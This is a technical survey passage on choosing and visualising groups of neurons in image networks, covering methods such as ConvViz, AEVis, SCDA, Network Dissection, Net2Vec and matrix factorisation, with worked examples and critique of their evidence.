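The most direct way to choose a group of neurons is by eye. An analyst runs a photograph through the network, scans one layer's activation maps for something that stands out, and marks it. The mark may cover a whole channel, a few cells or a rectangle. Software then sets all activations outside the mark to zero and renders the rest as an image, for example by backward projection. The analyst names the image and looks at other photographs to see whether the name still fits.

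Suppose a channel of GoogLeNet is active in four cells over a dog's ear. Marking those cells selects 4 of the layer's 100,352 neurons, and the resulting visualisation shows brown fur with a curved edge. "Floppy ear" is a reasonable guess at what the neurons detect, but so is "curved brown edge". Testing the channel on a photograph of a leather bag might show which guess is better.

### Keeping only the peaks of a map

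In *Visualization Methods for Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis written at Philips Research, Jacquemod (2017) automated part of this routine in a toolbox called ConvViz. The network under study locates stents and similar objects in X-ray frames and has nine convolutional layers of 32 channels each.

The user picks a frame and a layer, and ConvViz ranks the layer's channels by their highest activation on that frame. It keeps the neurons in the top channel's map whose activations are above 98% of the maximum. If the maximum is 10, for example, it keeps neurons above 9.8. ConvViz sets all other activations in the layer to zero, projects the remaining activations back to the pixels and draws a coloured square over each selected neuron's receptive field. Jacquemod ranked channels by their maximum rather than their average activation because a high average can come from several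 shapes that only roughly match the channel's pattern.

In the example video, doctors can find the stent by its two markers and a wire. The top two channels of the fifth layer were active on at least one marker in most frames, and from the sixth layer on, the top channels located the markers accurately. Jacquemod drew two contradictory hypotheses from these pictures: the network might need fewer layers, because the sixth already locates the markers, or it might need more, because no receptive field in the last layer covers the whole stent.

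Jacquemod did test a change based on a different display, a chart of each channel's highest activation on 20 randomly chosen images. Over 60% of the channels were hardly active on any of them. Setting their weights to zero did not reduce accuracy, and a smaller network without them, after further training, scored 0.801 for accuracy, up from 0.748, with 95% less computation. Some of the gain may be due to the extra training. With only 10 images, the chart was misleading because some channels looked dead when their pattern did not occur in the sample. Inactivity on a single photograph is even weaker evidence that a channel is dead.

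Backward projection took about 15 minutes per frame, too slow to run on the whole collection, so an analyst sees results for only some of the images. Jacquemod suggests clustering the images by their first-layer activations and choosing one from each cluster, which is less arbitrary than picking striking examples.

### Deciding which channel to open

The most active channel may have little to do with the network's answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a sheepdog photograph in which the most active channel they found detects a ball. Their tool, AEVis, looks for a small set of channels that would preserve the prediction $p$ on their own. It estimates the contribution of channel $c$ as

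$$q_c=\sum_{x,y}A_{x,y,c}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_{x,y,c}},$$

and then chooses a number $z_c$ between 0 and 1 for every channel in the layer so as to minimise

$$\Big(\sum_c(1-z_c)\,q_c\Big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_c z_c\Big)^2.$$

The first term penalises losing part of the prediction, and the second penalises keeping many channels. A ball neuron with an activation of 50 and a gradient of 0.001 contributes 0.05, while an ear neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.03 contributes 0.3.

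For the sheepdog, four of the top five channels detected ears, heads and similar features. The other responded to white stripes with dark edges, which Liu and colleagues could not explain until they loaded more sheepdog photographs. Many of the dogs had a white stripe between the eyes, which was hard to see in the first picture, and the activation maps showed that the channel was active there.

When the user opens a channel, AEVis shows its neurons on a grid, with positive activations in green and negative ones in red. In one panda photograph, the strongly active neurons are in the top right corner, where the panda's head is. To find what these neurons depend on, the tool runs the same kind of covering test as Zeiler and Fergus, with a patch 8 pixels wide, and then darkens the parts of the image that made little difference. This left only the head undarkened, whereas someone looking at the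 whole photograph might have concluded that the neurons detect an entire panda.

Liu and colleagues built AEVis to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. In their main case, the classifier ResNet101 labelled an altered image of a panda as a guenon monkey. An expert compared 11 altered panda images with the originals. The activations were almost identical in the early layers and diverged sharply at one later layer. The channel that differed most there detects black patches like a panda's ear, and it was much less active on the altered images. In the next layer, a channel that detects panda faces showed the same drop.

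That explains why the network did not recognise the panda, but not why it predicted a guenon. The expert found that a channel for monkey faces was active in the top right corner. There, the expert eventually noticed a dark strip between two bright ones, a pattern also found on a guenon's face. A different network, VGG-16, classified the same image as a beagle. A second expert attributed this to the panda's black ear, which had activated a channel for black noses.

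The ear explanation is better supported than the guenon explanation because it rests on a measured difference across 11 pairs of images. The guenon explanation depends on one expert's reading of one corner, and that expert already knew which label needed explaining. Someone who searched long enough could probably find something resembling part of a monkey's face in most photographs. Painting over the strip and running the image again would test the guenon explanation directly. Both experts had helped design AEVis, so other users may not have the same success with it.

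Liu and colleagues also found that selecting channels from one image can miss features of a class. The channels selected for a photograph of a panda's face did not include one that detects the black-and-white body. They found that channel when they ran the selection on a set of panda images.

### Marking cells by coordinate

*Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) lets the user select individual neurons. The user names a layer and one or more channels, then gives either a list of coordinates or two corners of a rectangle. The software sets all other activations to zero and draws a heat map of the remaining ones over the photograph. One example shows the neurons at (2, 8) and (5, 3) of a single channel in VGG-16's last convolutional layer.

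The heat map is meant to show how much the selection matters for a class, so the method weights each channel by its influence on the class score $Y$. If $M$ is the mask of selected neurons, the brightness of a cell is

$$H_{x,y}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,M_{x,y,c}\,A_{x,y,c}\Big).$$

An earlier method, Grad-CAM, sets $w_c$ to the average gradient of $Y$ over the channel's whole map. Its successor Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and gives every cell its own importance $\alpha$. Smooth Grad-CAM++ does the same with derivatives averaged over several copies of the photograph, each with random noise added:

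$$w_c=\sum_{x,y}\alpha_{x,y,c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(D^{(1)}_{x,y,c}\big),\qquad
\alpha_{x,y,c}=\frac{D^{(2)}_{x,y,c}}{2D^{(2)}_{x,y,c}+D^{(3)}_{x,y,c}\sum_{x',y'}A_{x',y',c}}.$$

$D^{(1)}$, $D^{(2)}$ and $D^{(3)}$ are the averaged first, second and third derivatives of $Y$ with respect to the neuron's activation. (Omeiza and colleagues print $D^{(1)}$ in the numerator of $\alpha$, but their formula for Grad-CAM++ has the second derivative there, so this looks like a misprint.)

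Although $\alpha$ differs from cell to cell, the formula sums over the cells to give each channel a single weight, $w_c$. If the user selects two neurons of the same channel with activations of 4 and 2, and $w_c$ is 0.5, they appear with brightnesses of 2 and 1, the same ratio as in the raw activation map. The heat map therefore cannot show which cell within a channel mattered more to the class. The weights change the relative brightness of neurons only when the selection combines several channels.

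Adding noise also means choosing the number of noisy copies and the strength of the noise. Omeiza and colleagues recommend varying both until the map looks satisfactory, so an analyst who expects to see a bird's legs can keep adjusting until the legs appear. The researchers compared their maps with those of the earlier methods on only a few images and judged them by eye.

### Sorting maps into named concepts

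Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, used five annotators to test whether different people would read the same maps in the same way. The layer of interest in their bird classifier had 4,096 channels, too many to inspect. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small add-on network that compresses these channels into five combinations and still reproduces the species score almost exactly. Each combination is a kind of group, although the add-on network selected its members.

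For each photograph, the researchers kept the fewest combinations, usually two or three, that together supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species. They traced each combination back to the pixels and laid the resulting heat map over the photograph. The paper calls these heat maps "activation maps", but they are not the grids of a layer. This produced about 1,500 heat maps from 691 photographs.

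The annotators saw all the maps for one species together, without being told which combination each came from. They sorted the maps into piles, called visual concepts, and gave each pile a name such as "eye" or "wing". They could leave maps out, and for most species they left out 20 to 40%. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the image or a stretch of background. Others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a pile.

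Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of annotators in several ways:

| Measure | Average over pairs |
|---|---|
| Maps that both named, as a share of maps that at least one named | 0.79 |
| Maps in matching piles, if each pile may match only one other | 0.78 |
| Maps in matching piles, if one pile may match several | 0.91 |
| Matched piles with equivalent names | 0.57 |
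| Matched piles where one name at least covers part of the other | 0.98 |

The last two rows match piles one to one and count each pair by the number of maps the two piles share. "Beak" and "nose" count as equivalent, but "wing" and "open wing" are treated as equivalent only in the last row.

The annotators thus agreed fairly well on which maps belong together, but much less on what to call them. The figure of 0.78 is inflated because the researchers matched the piles afterwards to maximise overlap. Even if two people each sorted the same maps into two piles at random, the best matching would cover at least half of the maps. Agreement varied by species, from 0.69 for mallards and common terns to 0.96 for red-winged blackbirds.

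If each of the five combinations had stood for one concept, the annotators would have put all its named maps in the same pile. On average, only 48 to 58% of the maps were in their combination's largest pile, depending on the annotator. Even groups trained to be few and independent were often mixtures of concepts by human standards.

The names did lead to a hypothesis worth testing. For one annotator, the explanation for 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs was only "eye". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues note that an expert might see this as a weakness of the classifier, or might learn that the eye is enough to identify the species.

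### Newer tools for selecting a region

More recent tools still let the user mark a region, but replace the channels with units that are supposed to be easier to name. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision transformers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, 24,576 in the paper's examples, and rewrites the activations at each position as a combination of a few of these directions. The user highlights some patches of a photograph. The tool finds the directions active in each patch, adds up each direction's activations over the highlighted patches, and shows other images that strongly activate the directions with the highest totals. Because the activations are summed, a direction that is very active in one patch can rank above one that is weakly active across the whole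 region.

The other images are the most valuable part of the display. Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" direction in the image model DINOv2 and found one that was active on pictures of Brazil. But the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps, so they dropped the label. The label fit a similar direction in CLIP better, since that direction stayed inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. Ulrich and Fong (2022), in *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, had already built a tool for this kind of comparison in convolutional networks. The user highlights a region, and the tool finds the dataset images with the most similar features. Whole images may help little with directions in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that such directions are often active in only a few patches, sometimes just one, and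 shows the patches instead.

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) names channels automatically, so the analyst doesn't choose the words. It adds a layer in which each channel is trained to match a phrase from a fixed list, using CLIP's scores for how well each phrase fits different parts of the training images. The user marks a point, a box or a free-form region, and the tool sums each phrase's map inside it and lists the phrases with the highest totals. The resulting interpretation depends on the phrase list and on CLIP.

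In one case, their network misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter. Marking the traffic lights brought up mostly phrases about signs. Benou and Riklin Raviv then raised "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" within the region, and the network gave the right answer. This supports the diagnosis less than it seems to, because the last layer computes a weighted sum of the phrases. Raising phrases that count towards "traffic light" therefore raises that score, whatever caused the original mistake.

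### How much the analyst gets to choose

Inspection is good for finding oddities that nobody would have known to test for, such as the ball in the sheepdog photograph. But there are so many possible selections that an analyst can easily find a convincing picture by chance. A 14-by-14 map contains 11,025 different rectangles, so a layer with 512 channels has about 5.6 million for a single photograph. If one in 10,000 looked meaningful by accident, there would still be more than 500 to find. The analyst also chooses the photograph and decides what the picture shows.

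Testing on held-out images limits how much the result depends on the choice of photograph. The analyst writes down the name and the selection rule, then applies both to images that played no part in choosing them. An analyst who marked fixed cells must first turn them into a reusable rule. The test should include images where the name predicts little activation, since looking only for matches would not have ruled out the "Brazil" label. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) includes a prompt for naming a feature by the property that separates strongly activating images from weakly activating ones, with both shown together.

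Having a second annotator leaves less room for one person's interpretation, provided neither sees the other's names. Agreement shows that the name is not peculiar to one person, but two people can make the same mistake. Both might write "eye" for a group that responds to any dark dot on a pale background. Agreement also does not show that the network uses the group. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that even coherent top images may not establish any influence on the network's behaviour.

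To check the choice of region, the analyst can compare it with randomly placed regions of the same size. For a 3-by-3 square on a 14-by-14 map, the analyst might draw 19 of the 144 possible positions at random, render them in the same way as the chosen one, and ask a colleague to pick the picture that best fits the name given to the chosen region. A colleague who is guessing will be right one time in 20. Comparing total activation would prove nothing, because the analyst probably picked the region for its high activation. Random squares that land on empty sky make the test too easy, so it is fairer to draw them from places with similar activation. They should also be well away from the chosen region, since neighbouring cells share most of their receptive fields and would give nearly the same picture.

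## Selecting by threshold and connected components: tests against labelled objects

A fixed rule always selects the same region from the same map, which removes the freedom an analyst has when marking regions by eye. Someone still has to choose its settings, but they can do so before seeing the photographs and then run the rule on thousands of them. If people have already outlined the objects in those photographs, the analyst can also measure how well the selected regions match the outlines.

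### From an activation tensor to one region

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2016) developed a rule of this kind, called SCDA, in *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval*. To find photographs of the same bird species or car model as a given photograph without using any labels, they first had to separate the object from the background. Single channels of VGG-16 were too unreliable for this. One channel was active on a pine warbler's tail in one photograph and on a black-capped vireo's head in another. The researchers reasoned that a place where many channels are active at once probably belongs to an object.

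SCDA has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through VGG-16 and record the activation tensor after the last pooling step. For an image 224 pixels wide, it has 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels.
2. Add up all the channels at each position, which gives a single map $G_{x,y}=\sum_c A_{x,y,c}$.
3. Compute the mean of $G$ over all positions and mark every position whose value is strictly above it.
4. Split the marked positions into connected components with a flood fill.
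5. Keep the component with the most cells, and select all 512 channels at its positions.

A flood fill starts at any marked cell and gives it label 1. It gives the same label to every marked neighbour of that cell, then to their marked neighbours, and continues until it finds no more. Then it moves to a marked cell that has no label yet and starts again with label 2. When every marked cell has a label, the number of cells with each label is the size of that component.

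In the mask notation, $M_{x,y,c}=S_{x,y}$, where $S$ is 1 inside the largest component and 0 elsewhere. SCDA thus selects positions and keeps every channel at each one. On bird photographs it kept about 40 positions on average, so a typical group contained some 20,000 neurons. Keeping only the largest component assumes that the photograph has one main object and that any active patches of background are smaller than that object.

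### One grid, several answers

A small example shows how much the result depends on the settings. Suppose the summed map is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}9&8&1&0\\7&6&0&1\\0&1&5&0\\1&0&0&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 16 values add up to 48, so the mean is 3, and six cells exceed it: 9, 8, 7 and 6 at the top left, the 5, and the 9 at the bottom right. If two cells count as neighbours only when they share an edge, the flood fill finds one component of four cells and two of one cell each. SCDA keeps the four cells at the top left and discards the 9 at the bottom right, although no cell in the map has a higher value. If touching at a corner also counts, the 6 touches the 5 and the 5 touches the 9, so all six cells form one component. Wei and colleagues do not specify which kind of contact counts in their description of the algorithm.

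Changing the threshold can have a similar effect:

| Threshold | Contact | Cells that pass | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | edges only | 10 | 7 cells, including the 5 |
| 3 (the mean) | edges only | 6 | 4 cells at the top left |
| 3 (the mean) | edges and corners | 6 | all 6 cells |
| 5 | edges and corners | 5 | 4 cells at the top left |

At a threshold of 0.5, a cell with a value of only 1 connects the 5 to the top-left patch. At a threshold of 5, the cell with value 5 is no longer selected, and the far 9 loses its connection even when cells that touch only at a corner count as connected.

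The grid's coarseness matters too. If $G$ were the map of a single channel and the network applied max pooling to each block of 2 by 2 cells, the result would be

$$\begin{pmatrix}9&1\\1&9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean is now 5 and two cells pass. If only cells that share an edge are connected, these two form separate components of equal size, so the rule has no largest component to keep. Before pooling, the rule kept the top-left patch because it had four cells, but pooling reduced those to one.

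Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph can also join separate patches if the software blends the values of neighbouring cells before applying the threshold. The point midway between the 5 and the bottom-right 9 gets the average of the four cells around it, (5 + 0 + 0 + 9)/4 = 3.5. This is above the threshold of 3, so the two cells become part of one patch. The point midway between the 6 and the 5 gets exactly 3, so with a slightly lower threshold all six cells would merge. Thresholding before enlarging avoids this but leaves a blocky outline.

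### How well the regions match labelled objects

Wei and colleagues tested the regions on four image collections in which people had drawn a box around each object. The researchers drew the smallest box that contained the selected region and counted it as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box exceeded 50%. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes with and without the component step. The last column gives results for an earlier method that also works without labels, but matches regions across images and doesn't use a deep network.

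| Collection | Threshold only | Threshold and largest component | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 45.18 | 76.79 | 69.37 |
| Dogs | 68.67 | 78.86 | 36.23 |
| Aircraft | 59.83 | 94.91 | 42.11 |
| Cars | 79.36 | 90.96 | 93.05 |

The component step made a large difference, especially for birds and aircraft, which mostly fill less than half of the picture. But part of this gain probably comes from scoring boxes instead of the regions themselves. Suppose the object in the example grid occupies exactly the four cells at the top left. The box around all six marked cells covers the whole grid, so its IoU with the object is 4/16 = 0.25 and it fails. The six cells themselves have an IoU of 4/6 = 0.67 and would pass. A single stray cell can lower a box's IoU much more than a mask's, and an analyst visualising a group works with the mask.

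The retrieval test measures whether the activations in the selected region are useful for recognising the object. For each channel, SCDA records the average and the maximum over the selected positions, then compares photographs by the cosine similarity of the resulting 1,024 numbers. Wei and colleagues also ran the test with all positions included. Selection raised the mean average precision for the top result on all six collections they tried, by 2.2 points (birds, 57.5 to 59.7) to 5.9 points (aircraft, 47.4 to 53.3). On cars, two existing retrieval methods that don't cut out a single object still did better, scoring 44.9 and 46.5 against SCDA's 38.2. The comparison doesn't show how much the component step contributed, because it adds the threshold and the component step together.

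Both tests evaluate which positions are selected. A region can cover a bird almost perfectly while its 512 channels respond to feathers, beaks, branches and sky, and neither test would show which of those channels belong together.

### Other rules for choosing a region

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced class activation mapping, which weights the channels by class instead of adding them up equally. It applies to networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and compute each class's score as a weighted sum of these averages. Using a class's weights to sum the channels at each position gives a heat map of the evidence for that class, much like one from Grad-CAM, which builds on this method.

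To locate an object, Zhou and colleagues mark the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected component. In the example grid, 20% of 9 is 1.8, so the same six cells pass as before. If the top-left cell were 40 instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 8, and only that cell and the far 9 would exceed it. A threshold at the mean would rise only to 4.9, and the same six cells would still pass. One very active cell can therefore cause a threshold based on the maximum to miss most of an object.

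SCDA and class activation mapping both work on one photograph at a time. In a photograph of a person on a bicycle, SCDA may select the person, the bicycle and a road sign. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization*, tried to solve this by using a set of photographs that share one kind of object. They collect the list of 512 activations at every position of every photograph and find the first principal component, the direction along which these lists vary most. If $\xi$ is that direction and $\bar A_c$ is channel $c$'s average over the whole set, each position gets the value

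$$P_{x,y}=\sum_c \xi_c\,(A_{x,y,c}-\bar A_c).$$

Positions with a positive value count as the shared object. The procedure then keeps the largest component, as in SCDA. This amounts to SCDA with learned channel weights and a threshold at the average over the whole set instead of over one photograph. Because the threshold comes from the whole set, a photograph may have no positive positions, in which case the object is probably absent. SCDA always marks at least one cell unless all cells have the same value.

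The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since $-\xi$ captures as much variation as $\xi$, so someone has to check that the object is on the positive side.

On photographs with one main object each, Deep Descriptor Transforming located 88.1% of the objects correctly, compared with 83.2% for SCDA. The gap was larger on PASCAL VOC 2007, where most photographs contain several objects (46.9% against 29.5%), and larger still for six kinds of object that VGG-19 had not been trained to recognise (69.1% against 37.8%). Many of the wheelchair photographs also showed people, but the method usually found the wheelchair. It did poorly on some common classes in PASCAL VOC 2007, correctly locating only 7.2% of people, 8.5% of bottles and 9.4% of chairs. Wei and colleagues nevertheless write that it works well on small objects such as bottles and chairs. It did locate those two more often than most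 of the other methods in the comparison.

A longer version of the work, *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), repeats the calculation on the preceding convolutional layer. The outlines there are finer, but positions on other objects also pass the threshold. Keeping only the positions that pass in both layers raised the result on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 46.9% to 48.5%.

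Wei and colleagues also plotted the second principal component for four dog photographs. This is the direction with the most variation among those at right angles to the first component. The map separated the dog's head from its torso, which suggests that one set of photographs can yield several groups of channels, each with its own region, although four photographs are little evidence.

All these rules use a single threshold. Siméoni, Avrithis and Chum (2019), in *Local Features and Visual Words Emerge in Activations*, instead look for regions that stay nearly the same as the threshold changes. They search each channel's map separately and may keep several regions, even one inside another. In the example grid, with edge contact, the four cells at the top left form the same component at every threshold from 1 up to just below 6. The bottom-right 9 is a separate component at every threshold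 from 0 up to just below 9. Both are stable, so this rule would keep the 9, which SCDA discards, unless it also set a minimum size.

Siméoni and colleagues replace each region with an ellipse and match ellipses of the same channel between two photographs of a building. They then look for the one shift and stretch that aligns the most pairs. With VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, re-ranking search results this way raised mean average precision on Oxford landmarks from 44.8 to 51.1, but on Paris landmarks only from 65.7 to 66.2. With one network that the researchers had retrained for retrieval, the Oxford score fell from 63.9 to 62.7. They attribute this drop to the small number of channels and the strong correlation between the channels' maps. The Oxford gain suggests that a channel tends to mark the same part of a building in different views, but the test doesn't show what those parts are because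 it uses no outlines of them.

The rules compare as follows, together with Network Dissection, which the next part describes:

| Method | Channels in the map | Threshold | Cells kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCDA | all, equal weights | mean of the map | largest component |
| Class activation mapping | all, weighted for one class | 20% of the maximum | largest component |
| Deep Descriptor Transforming | all, weights from a set of images | average over the set | largest component |
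| Stable regions | one | many | every stable component |
| Network Dissection | one | top 0.5% over a dataset | all that pass |

### Scoring single channels against labelled concepts

The tests so far used boxes around whole objects. To find out what a channel detects, the analyst needs outlines of many different things. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel on a black cat's leg, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

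For each channel $c$, the method finds the threshold $T_c$ that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. On a 14-by-14 map, that is about one cell per image on average, although a channel that detects something rare may mark large areas in a few images and nothing in the rest. Because each channel has its own threshold, the method does not favour channels with large activations.

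The method then enlarges each map to the size of the labels and marks the pixels at or above $T_c$. Its score for channel $c$ and concept $k$ is the IoU over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{c,k}=\frac{\sum_{\text{images}}|\,\text{marked}\cap\text{labelled }k\,|}{\sum_{\text{images}}|\,\text{marked}\cup\text{labelled }k\,|}.$$

If a channel marks 300 pixels, a dog covers 700 and they share 200, the IoU is 200/(300 + 700 − 200) = 0.25. The sums include images without a dog as long as they have labels of the same category, so marking cars lowers a dog channel's score. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its highest IoU with any concept is above 0.04, and name it after that concept. They score a layer by the number of different concepts that have a detector in it.

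A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their area. The score depends on the size of the concept. If a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 10%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even if every marked pixel lies within the concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, such a channel cannot pass. According to Bau and colleagues, other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This makes the comparison between networks more trustworthy than the label on any one channel.

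Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with the marked patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test covered channels for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns found there. One channel was automatically labelled "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Both fit the marked pixels, and an overlap score can't distinguish between them unless the dataset contains other horizontal lines that are labelled as such.

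Overlap scores show where a channel is active, but not which property of that place activates it. A fur detector can score well for "dog" because dogs are covered in fur. As Bau and colleagues point out, a channel that consistently detects something not labelled in Broden will still score poorly.

### Are single channels special?

Network Dissection also made it possible to test whether channels are a sensible starting point. Any layer has infinitely many directions, and earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, a group of channels with arbitrary weights would be as good a starting point as any single channel. The opposite view is that the channels form a privileged basis, in which training aligns meaningful features with individual channels.

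Bau and colleagues compared the two views by rotating a layer. A rotation replaces the channels with new ones, each a weighted combination of all the old ones, without losing information. Take two channels, one for cats and one for cars, with activations $a$ and $b$. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$a'=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad b'=\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}.$$

A cat with activations (4, 0) becomes (2.8, −2.8), and a car with (0, 4) becomes (2.8, 2.8). The new channel $a'$ responds equally to the cat and the car. The two new channels together still distinguish cats from cars, and a following layer that first undoes the rotation would produce the same answers as before.

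Randomly rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places, reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Since the rotated layer contains the same information, the drop means the labelled concepts line up with individual channels far more often than with random directions. A later paper by the same group, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), came to the same conclusion for channels in general.

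This supports using channels as building blocks and is evidence against using groups with random weights. It provides little evidence about groups chosen for a reason, because a random direction in this layer mixes 256 channels, most of them unrelated, while an analyst might combine the three that respond to wheels.

### One channel or a weighted combination

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested such chosen combinations. They used the same dataset and nearly the same thresholds, but let each concept draw on every channel of the layer. A position counts as part of the concept if

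$$\sum_c w_c\,[A_{x,y,c}>T_c]>0,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_c$ come from training on labelled outlines. For comparison, they also picked the single best channel for each concept. Both choices used one part of the data and both scores came from another, so a combination could not win just by memorising the training images.

Negative weights let a group of channels detect an object that no channel in the group detects alone. Suppose one channel is active on cats and cars, and another only on cats. With weights of 1 and −2, a car position gets 1 and is selected, while a cat position gets 1 − 2 = −1 and is not. The formula cannot, however, require two channels to be active together. If neither channel is enough on its own, neither weight is positive, so their sum isn't positive either. An added constant would solve this, but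 the published formula for outlines has none. The formula therefore cannot represent a group that detects cars only when a cat-and-car channel and a car-and-boat channel are both active.

On average the combinations beat the best single channel, both at outlining concepts and at deciding whether an image contains them. For some colours they scored up to four times as high. Fong and Vedaldi then limited the number of channels. For outlining, the average score was highest with 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The scores for materials and parts fell with more than 8 channels. For deciding whether a concept is present, scenes needed only about 15 channels, while most other categories levelled off at around 50. Later researchers have used the figure for objects as a standard setting. For example, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*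 includes a 16-channel version of Net2Vec among its baselines.

The results of Net2Vec and the rotation test are compatible. Single channels match labelled concepts better than random combinations do, but fitted combinations match best. An analyst looking for the group of channels that represents "dog" should probably expect about 16, many of which also help represent other concepts.

There are two reasons for caution about Net2Vec's results. First, its outlining score covers only images that contain the concept. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, its response to cars doesn't lower its score on cat photographs unless they also contain cars. The test for presence is stricter because half of its images lack the concept. Second, the labels determine the weights, so a good fit doesn't show that later layers combine the channels in the same way.

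### From a component to a picture

Most of this work uses regions to find objects or compare networks, and highlights those regions on the photograph. Wei and colleagues went slightly further with SCDA by compressing the features of the selected regions into a few hundred weighted combinations, or directions, and sorting the photographs by one direction at a time. The top photographs often shared something visible, such as birds on water or aircraft with propellers, though the researchers judged this by eye. The sorting shows real images for each direction, using features from only the largest component.

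Making an optimised image from a component would join two separate lines of work. A survey by Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, lists activation maximisation and Network Dissection as different methods, both for individual neurons. Nothing technical prevents the combination. The analyst would compute a map for one photograph, apply a threshold and label the components. The chosen component gives the positions $S$. Using all the channels there, as SCDA does, would include those that are equally active everywhere in the photograph. One remedy, similar to the weights that Webb and colleagues used for clusters of cell images, is to weight each channel by how much more active it is inside the component than outside:

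$$d_c=\max\!\big(0,\ \text{mean inside}-\text{mean outside}\big).$$

The analyst then optimises an image from noise for the mask $S_{x,y}\,d_c$, or for $d$ alone if the pattern may appear anywhere.

The settings would affect this picture as much as they affect the region. With 512 channels, the example grid gives a group of 4 × 512 = 2,048 neurons if only cells that share an edge count as connected, and 6 × 512 = 3,072 if cells that touch at a corner count too. The larger group also covers the bottom right of the photograph. Rendering both groups, and a third chosen with a slightly different threshold, would show whether the picture depends on these choices. Rendering the second-largest component as well would guard against discarding a small but important peak.

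The analyst could then use the labelled datasets to test the name they gave the picture. If it looks like a dog's ear, they can apply the direction $d$ to held-out labelled photographs and measure its overlap with "ear". A low score would count against the name, provided the map's coarse cells can match the labelled outlines. If the score for "dog" is as high as the score for "ear", the group may respond to fur, which the analyst could check with photographs of cats or fur coats.

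## Grouping by matrix factorisation: decompositions of recorded activations

SCDA selects a connected component of positions and keeps all 512 channels at each one, whereas matrix factorisation selects positions and channels together. The factorisation decomposes a network's activations for one or more photographs into a sum of a few patterns. Each pattern is a group of neurons with its own heat map and direction, and the analyst needs no threshold or labelled objects to find it.

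### Neuron groups in a single photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the method for GoogLeNet. A notebook published with the article, which uses the visualisation library Lucid, carries it out in five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record one layer's activation tensor.
2. Flatten the tensor into a table $A$ with one row per position and one column per channel. A layer of 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives 196 rows and 512 columns.
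3. Approximate $A$ by the product of two smaller tables, $H$ and $W$, that contain no negative numbers. $H$ has a column for each group, and $W$ has a row for each group. The default is six groups.
4. Fold each column of $H$ back into a grid, which gives the group's heat map. Treat the matching row of $W$ as a direction and optimise a small image for it.
5. Estimate how much each group contributed to a class score.

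The third step is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It looks for the tables that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{p,c}\Big(A_{p,c}-\sum_{k}H_{p,k}\,W_{k,c}\Big)^2,\qquad H,W\ge 0,$$

where $p$ runs over positions, $c$ over channels and $k$ over groups. Six groups in the layer above take 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers, about 4% of the 100,352 activations they summarise.

In an example table with four positions and three channels, group 1 has the channel weights (2, 1, 0) and group 2 has (0, 1, 2).

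| Position | Weight in group 1 | Weight in group 2 | Group 1 adds | Group 2 adds | Row of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | (4, 3, 2) |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 6) | (0, 3, 6) |

Position 2 and channel 2 belong to both groups. The neuron where they meet has an activation of 3, of which group 1 supplies 2 and group 2 supplies 1. Cutting the table by position or by channel would assign that neuron's whole activation to one group.

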